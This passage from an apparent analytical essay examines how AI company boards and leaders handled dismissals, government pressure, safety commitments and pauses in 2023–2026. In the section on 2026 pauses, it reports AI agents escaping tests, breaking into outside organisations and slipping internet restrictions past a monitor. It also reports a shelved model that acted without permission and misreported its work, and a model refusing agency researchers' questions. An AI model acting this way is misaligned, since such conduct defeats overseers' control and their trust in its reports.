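Soon after leaving the board, Toner wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", according to Robison. WilmerHale found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal.

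The directors' complaints about candour did include safety matters. Murati testified that Altman had once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the company's internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Sutskever's memo included a similar episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, but he admitted in his deposition that he knew of it only from Murati. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it.

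McCauley gave the clearest safety reason for the dismissal. According to the Piedmont Exedra, she testified that people increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit was overseeing the business, at a time when "the stakes" for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Her concern is reasonable even if no release was at issue, because directors cannot know when to stop a release if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews. The dismissal was therefore closer to a board trying to restrain its chief executive than to owners punishing one for caution.

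### Nvidia's refusal to take Huang back

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models. Huang co-founded the company and ran it for 33 years. On 8 November 2026, Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation, and three days later it accepted his resignation as chief executive and director. According to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026), neither the company's securities filing nor its press release gave a reason. By 12 November, when the company announced the resignation, its shares had fallen by as much as 19% in less than a week, a loss of more than $855 billion.

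Nvidia's board had prepared better than OpenAI's. Its independent members hired outside lawyers before Huang left. The board made Colette Kress, the finance chief since 2013, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, as chair.

Huang's supporters published an open letter asking the board to bring him back while investigators established the facts. Financial Express' *'Bring Jensen back'* reported that it had more than 172,000 signatures by 16 November, 8,583 of them from people who described themselves as current employees. Those 8,583 would be about a fifth of the workforce. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter* reported that the organisers had not verified where signatories worked, and that some people listed said they had never signed. Nader Khalil, a senior employee, also wrote to the directors and to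 Huang's roughly 60 direct reports to warn that valuable people were thinking of leaving.

On 17 November Huang said he would be honoured to return. On the company's earnings call that afternoon, Jones replied that the board had unanimously accepted his resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", according to NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Kress told CNBC the same thing.

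The fund managers Gavin Baker and Brad Gerstner urged Nvidia's board not to rush to replace Huang. But Richard Windsor, a technology analyst, expected large institutional shareholders to oppose his return until the investigations ended, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Board Rejects CEO Return as Support Campaign Grows*. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the company to hire an outsider.

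### President Trump's intervention

President Trump disagreed with his Treasury secretary. He had already signalled support for Huang, and on Friday 20 November he told reporters that he wanted Huang to apologise and go back to work, according to Outlook India's *'He's A National Treasure'*. A source told Semafor that Trump had dialled into an Nvidia board meeting to argue for Huang, according to TheWrap's *Trump Reportedly Joined Nvidia Board Meeting to Push for Jensen Huang's Return*. Trump would not confirm this but said he was "represented at the board".

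The directors voted on 22 November to reinstate Huang and announced it the next morning, six days after Jones had ruled it out. Nvidia said that the vote was unanimous, that meetings with Huang had convinced the board he was candid, and that "senior levels of the United States government" had given it input. That input made the directors confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump was blunter, telling CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted to do," according to The Irish Times' *Trump says he convinced Nvidia board to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026).

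Trump likes to take credit, so his word does not prove that he changed the directors' minds. But the timing supports his claim. By 17 November the directors already knew about the open letter, the warnings about staff and the fall in the share price, and they still refused. Between then and the vote, they met Huang and heard from the government. The directors could not find out for themselves what the intelligence agencies knew, so an official assurance removed a strong reason for keeping Huang out and gave them a respectable explanation for changing course.

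Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher on 23 November, at $165.57, according to Associated Press' *Trump says ‘I believe my intervention was very important’*. That was still about 31% below their October record. Some of the rise presumably reflected relief about the national security questions rather than Huang's value as a manager. Trump may have gained from the rise. He had disclosed owning at least $1 million of Nvidia stock in 2025, and reported 28 purchases and 15 sales of it in the first nine months of 2026. The White House says that outside advisers manage his investments and that there is no conflict of interest.

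His support did not protect Huang from scrutiny by other parts of government. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked which officials had advised the board and what they had told it, and a Senate committee called Huang to testify in December. California's attorney general had served Nvidia with a subpoena on 19 November, and his office said Huang's return had not resolved its questions, according to Observer.

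### What the boards' legal positions changed

The two boards had very different legal positions. If independence from investors were enough to make a dismissal last, OpenAI's directors should have held out much longer than Nvidia's.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who elected the directors | The directors themselves | Shareholders, every year |
| Whom or what the directors served | The nonprofit's mission | The company and its stockholders |
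| Staff support for the chief executive | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave | About 8,600 of 42,000 signed a letter, unverified |
| From announced departure to announced return | 4 days | 11 days |
| Directors who left | Three of the four who dismissed him | None announced |

OpenAI's directors gave way sooner, and most of them lost their seats. Their legal position protected them from being voted out, but it could not stop employees from leaving to join Microsoft. The directors would then have controlled a company with almost no staff.

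Because nobody could legally remove the directors, Altman's supporters needed their consent to a settlement. In return, the directors secured an investigation, a seat for D'Angelo on the new board, and Altman's temporary exclusion from it.

Nvidia's directors would have faced shareholders at the next annual meeting, and they owed those shareholders a duty that OpenAI's directors did not owe investors. That duty made it easier to reinstate Huang. Once the government had answered the security question, they could defend his reinstatement as an ordinary business judgement and keep their seats. They also continued their investigation, set up an independent committee on national security and export controls, and began looking for a chief compliance officer. Unlike Altman, Huang rejoined the board at once.

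### Protection that no charter grants

The replacement argument holds only if owners who dislike an executive's decision can find somebody else to run the company. OpenAI's board found two interim chief executives in three days but could not make the staff work for either. A chief executive whom employees, investors and powerful officials will follow therefore has protection that does not come from a charter and that a board cannot easily remove.

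This protection doesn't depend on whether the chief executive is careful. Altman's supporters at OpenAI included people who worried about safety. According to an account on Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher there, told the jury that she had signed the employees' letter because she expected the staff to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Both signatures helped restore Altman's power to run OpenAI as he liked, though neither signer was endorsing how he ran it.

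In principle, a cautious chief executive could use the same loyalty to survive a costly delay, but it would probably be weaker when she needed it. If OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman for holding back a model for a year, the delay might already have reduced the price that Thrive Capital would pay for employees' shares, and Microsoft would have had less reason to hire someone who was not releasing products. Some employees would have followed him because they agreed with him, but those motivated by money would have had reason to prefer a successor who would release models sooner. Neither Altman nor Huang was in this position, because each had made his staff and investors much richer.

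Staff support does not always get a chief executive reinstated. After investors pushed Travis Kalanick out as chief executive of Uber in 2017, more than 1,000 employees signed a petition for his return, but he did not get the job back. Kalanick later signed the open letter for Huang. Unlike Uber's main investors, who wanted Kalanick gone, OpenAI's largest investor offered jobs to its ousted chief executive and his staff.

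Murati's testimony suggests another explanation for OpenAI's reversal, that the directors managed the dismissal badly. They gave staff almost no reasons and had not secured the support of the executive they put in charge. Nvidia's experience is some evidence that incompetence was not the whole explanation, because its board hired lawyers, had an experienced successor ready and still reversed itself. But Nvidia's directors also said very little in public about their reasons, and the main complaint in the open letter was that nobody had shown its signatories the evidence.

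A board that wants to restrain a popular chief executive would do better to prepare evidence it can publish, agree on a successor with the senior staff, and speak to the largest investor beforehand. But any of those people could warn the chief executive, who would then have time to organise supporters before the directors voted. Sutskever kept his memo secret to avoid this, and the secrecy left the board without allies when it announced its decision.

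## AI companies that refused, paused or gave way in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its limits on how the American military could use Claude, although the government threatened to punish it. The same month, it withdrew its promise to stop developing models whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The same founders ran the company and the same trust was behind its board both times, so its leaders and structure alone cannot explain why it held firm in one case and gave way in the other.

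### The limits the Pentagon wanted removed

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By early 2026 the military was using Claude in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the military used it in the January operation in which American forces captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision, or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

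In February Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, demanded that Anthropic drop both limits and allow every lawful use. Amodei refused, arguing that current models were too unreliable to control weapons by themselves and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. That is a serious argument, particularly if a model might refuse an instruction during an operation. But the Pentagon could have addressed this concern by ending the contract and buying another company's model.

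President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Hegseth determined under two statutes that the company was a supply chain risk, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government normally reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic lost its military contracts, and other contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department.

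OpenAI moved to replace it within hours of Trump's order, announcing an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said that the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, and that the Pentagon should offer every company the same terms. But the agreement also allowed all lawful uses, so its limits depended heavily on what law and military policy already forbade. Critics pointed this out, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans.

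The replacement argument fits these events fairly well, since Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting a capable model. But the refusal turned two obscure contract terms into a public controversy, and OpenAI might not have asked for its later wording without that controversy.

### How two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the first statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system, did not cover Anthropic. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by acting "based on a desire to make a public example" of the company (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain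 risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026), and her permanent injunction still blocks it.

A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) described the ruling as a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a system, and the majority read it as applying even if the supplier means no harm. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that the department skipped required procedures before excluding the company, but the majority treated the omission as harmless.

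The majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer questions from researchers at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Officials feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a real operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this statute also required the supplier to be malicious.

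The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. The appeals court found that the order it reviewed followed from the company's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy. If both rulings stand, an executive can publicly explain why her company refuses such a term, but the government may treat the refusal itself as a security risk.

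National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its plans. That would make a similar refusal more dangerous for the next company. In October, Anthropic made much the same argument when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because that court had reversed rulings in the executive branch's favour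 in three major cases since 2018.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation. No court has tested that estimate. The contract itself was worth $200 million, about 1.2% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The designation was the larger threat, because many of Anthropic's business customers also work for the Pentagon and might have dropped Claude altogether to be safe.

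Most of the damage Amodei might have feared did not happen. The military kept using Claude during the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker, and in November investors paid a record sum for the company's shares. But he could not have known in February how many customers would leave or how the courts would rule, so refusing took more resolve than it seems in hindsight.

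The dispute has continued since Anthropic's listing. On 20 November, the day after the company's shares began trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic and its products were "definitely supply chain risks". The shares had closed at $97.17 the day before and were trading at about $87.63 that morning. They had already fallen 13% from their opening price before he spoke, so his interview can explain at most part of the decline. The prospectus lists both the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation among the risks to shareholders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

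There is no public sign that anyone tried to dismiss Amodei over the refusal. The founders' 50.1% of the votes cannot be the reason, because Anthropic planned to issue the share that carries those votes only immediately before the offering. In February a large enough majority of investors could still have ended the trust. Amodei had some protection from impatient investors, since two of the largest, Amazon and Google, held shares without ordinary votes, and the company had raised $30 billion that month. But the punishment came from a customer with the powers of a government, which could hurt the company without having any say over who ran it. Only the courts could protect Anthropic from that. Lin provisionally blocked one of the two designations on 26 March, within weeks of Hegseth's decision, but the other is still in force.

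### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. It originally committed the company to pause if those safeguards could not keep up with the models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

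Jared Kaplan, one of the seven co-founders, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if the company stopped while its competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that tests often cannot establish whether a model has become dangerous, and that governments had not adopted the common rules it once expected. It replaced the old promise with regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of safety goals. OpenAI had likewise said in 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

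Anthropic's reasoning closely follows the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. But the lead may never be large enough. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead of the others for long. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and its managers will more easily conclude that a rival is close behind when they want to continue.

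Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Time that he worried about moving away from fixed thresholds, because danger could then rise gradually without setting off an alarm. Transformer, an AI policy publication, titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic's defenders can answer that its leaders would probably have broken the old promise when it mattered. Such a promise also gives a company a strong reason to read unclear test results as safe, because a finding of danger would require it to stop.

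The change weakens the position of a chief executive who wants to delay a model. Under the old policy she could tell her board that the company had already promised to pause, and since January 2026 California law has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Under the new policy the directors can reply that a rival is too close. The change also removes a restraint on a careless chief executive. Anthropic's rules require the board to approve changes to the policy and to consult the trust, but the trust has no veto. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had a similarly weak right to be consulted when Unilever replaced their chief executive.

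Nobody at Anthropic lost a job over this decision either. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing in the Pentagon dispute, but it could keep building models. A pause would have interrupted the work its revenue and influence depend on. Anthropic's leaders therefore seem willing to lose a good deal of money to limit how people use Claude, but unwilling to lose their place among the leading developers. They may sincerely believe that the world is safer with a careful company near the front, but they also own a large part of the company, so this belief suits their financial interests.

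### Pauses that followed accidents

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work later in the year. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the summer pauses. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* covers the September pause. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards it for success.

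| Company | What it paused | What had gone wrong | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same break-in | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training exercises | Claude broke into three outside organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training |
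| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training got around its internet restrictions | Until it had further safeguards |

In the September case, the agent exploited a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed government websites.

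All these pauses followed an accident, which makes them weaker evidence of resistance to competitive pressure than they seem. After a public break-in, customers want reassurance and officials ask questions, so the company is also under pressure to pause. The chief executive does not have to persuade her board that the danger is real, as she might if she were acting on a private warning from her safety team.

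The pauses also did the companies little harm that outsiders can measure. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra, then its strongest public model, on 3 September. Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. Even an unprotected executive could probably keep their job after a delay this short. Rivals carried on during the pauses. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August.

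### The model OpenAI held back

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the case of an executive whose safety team advises against a release. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026. On 28 September it said it would not, because in its own tests the model sometimes went ahead with work without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done.

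Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and making it persist when a task becomes difficult. The model gave up less easily than earlier models but was more likely to exceed its authority.

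These faults were commercial problems as well as safety problems. A business that pays an agent to do a week's work does not want it to exceed its instructions and then misreport the result. A chief executive who cared only about profit might have held this model back too, at least until the engineers had improved it.

OpenAI also had other products to sell. It had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range the week before and said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference, which was awkward but not ruinous. It was not yet listed, so it had no public share price to fall. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days afterwards, so customers who wanted a newer model could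 go to a competitor.

OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra on sale, although Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it was more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off, so customers were using a safer product. Still, OpenAI applied its high standard to a model it had not yet sold, and withdrawing one that customers already relied on would have been much more expensive.

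The foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had the power to order a halt, but neither CBS News nor Mint reports that it took part in the decision. The public explanation came from Jain, who works for management. The committee may have influenced the decision without voting, because managers who expect a halt have good reason to hold the model back themselves and avoid the embarrassment. It is just as possible that they would have made the same decision without a committee. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing when the committee saw the test results and what it advised.

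OpenAI's directors also had legal protection, because they had a duty to put the mission first on safety. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the company's original plan, describes this duty as the most important of the 20 concessions that the attorneys general obtained. No investor publicly objected to the delay, so the duty remains untested.

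### A delay that only the founder could order

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, presumably because companies could manage the risks themselves.

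Zuckerberg's supervoting shares protected him from dismissal over the delay, but they would also have protected him if he had launched the model over his directors' objections.

His account needs some independent support. A company that is late for technical reasons looks better if it blames the delay on caution, and outsiders can rarely tell which is the real reason. Meta would make its claim more convincing by publishing what its testers found and what it changed before the launch.

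### The call to slow down together

In September 2026 several people at the leading companies said publicly that the race was moving too fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment (making an AI system act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, Boston 25 News reported.

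On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal. Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

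The prospectus Anthropic filed six weeks later is consistent with this. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company will accept the embedded evaluators but will do the rest only if its rivals do the same. He also thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Playing this down is perhaps to be expected in a document for investors, but it gives future shareholders a reason to complain if the costs turn out to be high.

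A company that pauses alone risks losing customers to its rivals, which helps explain why none wants to. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Many customers would leave during a pause as better models appeared, though some would stay, so revenue would fall by less than 80%. Freely downloadable models trail the best commercial ones by only about four months, according to the research institute Epoch AI. If that gap held and only Anthropic stopped improving its models for four months, its customers could then download a roughly comparable model for free. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its precautions may let less careful rivals improve their models faster.

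A coordinated slowdown would remove much of this disadvantage. But competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law, so they would probably need a government's help. The American government was unwilling to help. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that the country could not pause because China would not.

It is therefore hard to tell from these statements how much the people who made them would give up. Somebody who sincerely wants every company to slow down, and believes that stopping alone achieves nothing, would say what Amodei said, but so would somebody who wanted to appear responsible without giving anything up. Lobbying is a better guide, because companies can support binding rules without slowing down first. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts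 and other states. OpenAI pointed to safeguards that no law yet required, including a planned policy on reporting serious incidents.

Embedded evaluators would make a difference even without the other steps. They could tell a board or trust about a danger that managers preferred to ignore, and support a chief executive who wanted to delay. How useful they are will depend on who can dismiss them and whether they may publish what they find.

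### The people in charge of safety

A chief executive can at least order a delay, but the head of a safety team usually has to persuade someone else to order one. The head of a safety team also has no voting power in the company and doesn't have thousands of employees who will threaten to leave in support.

Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in May 2024 is the best-known example. He led a team that studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by 2023. When he resigned, he said his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed and that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike was able to continue his career at Anthropic, which he joined within weeks, but resigning ended his influence over OpenAI's models.

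News reports that month revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI withdrew the threat after it became public. Until then, a safety researcher who explained why she had resigned might have lost most of her savings.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired, says his announcement followed a reorganisation that brought the safety and research teams closer together. The safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, as does Jain, Heidecke's interim replacement. Heidecke did not publicly blame the company, and nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI pushed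 him out for resisting a release.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the company's reasons in a memo. He wrote that coordinating safety work had become harder than ever because the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often. He said the new arrangement would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

That argument is reasonable, because a team that sees a model only in the last week can do little except object, whereas one that works alongside the researchers can change how they train it. But the same executive now answers for both research progress and warnings that might interrupt it. Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks suggests that a risk officer's standing matters, and Jain is one step further from the directors than someone who reports directly to the chief executive.

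Chen's memo also describes conditions in which Frimpong (2026) expects safety reviews to lose their influence. His paper, *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company keeps its formal ethical oversight but the oversight stops affecting decisions. According to him, shorter development cycles leave less time for review, and reviewers who cannot take an objection to someone with more authority become mere advisers. He relied on governance documents, public statements and published reports. These can illustrate the process but cannot establish how often competition causes it, since a company might also ignore its reviewers because its managers disagree with them.

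GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved less than three months after the reorganisation, which counts against the fear that the new reporting line would silence the safety team. Jain kept the job after publicly explaining why the model had failed. But the managers above Jain evidently supported the decision. A better test would be a model that the safety team wanted to stop and the research leadership wanted to release.

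Some safety researchers have no leverage except resignation. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which made his protest unusually expensive. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade, but said he believed the company was trying its best. Hubinger evidently felt safe enough to say this while still working there, but neither man's statement stopped a release.

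### Whether conviction separated Anthropic from OpenAI

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA compares OpenAI and Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*. He writes in the abstract, reproduced on LexBlog, that OpenAI had the industry's most elaborate controls for protecting a mission but did not visibly resist the government's demands. Anthropic had less elaborate controls, but its leader was willing to risk the company's commercial survival. Goldblatt concludes that "leadership conviction, not corporate form" made the difference.

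The strongest support for Goldblatt's view is that the two structures are so similar. Both have what Fried and Reiter call mission guardians, who can override investors. If both had that protection and only one resisted, the protection was not enough to produce resistance. He is also right that no company's charter can stop a determined government.

But the two companies faced different choices. Anthropic already had a contract containing its limits, and the Pentagon wanted it to give them up in public. OpenAI was negotiating new work on classified systems and could present any restriction it obtained as a success. People find it harder to abandon a position they have announced than to accept a compromise they have just negotiated, so some of the difference may have come from where each company started. OpenAI also says it shared Anthropic's two concerns and found a better way to deal with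 them. Even if its wording was inadequate, that would not show that its leaders had no convictions.

Corporate form may have mattered even though this comparison cannot show it. Both companies had owners with limited power over the board, so this protection cannot explain why the companies behaved differently, but it may have been necessary for either to resist. To learn what the structures contributed, Goldblatt would need to study a developer with an equally determined leader and an ordinary board that impatient investors could replace.

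Anthropic's founders also had plenty of money, fast-growing sales to private customers and little reason to expect that their board would dismiss them. Even a moderately determined executive might have refused in that position. Giving in would also have risked losing employees, many of whom had joined partly because the company promised to be careful, and rivals were eager to hire them. Amodei and his colleagues had chosen those employees. His conviction and the institution around him had reinforced each other for five years, so it is difficult to credit the refusal to one rather than the other.

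A leader's general strength of character also doesn't explain the rest of the year well. The leaders who defied the Pentagon had given up the promise to pause in the same week. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in February and held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, under the same chief executive, Sam Altman, and the same corporate form. But the consequences of holding firm were different. In September OpenAI had other models to sell, and after a summer of accidents a release could have hurt it more than a delay.
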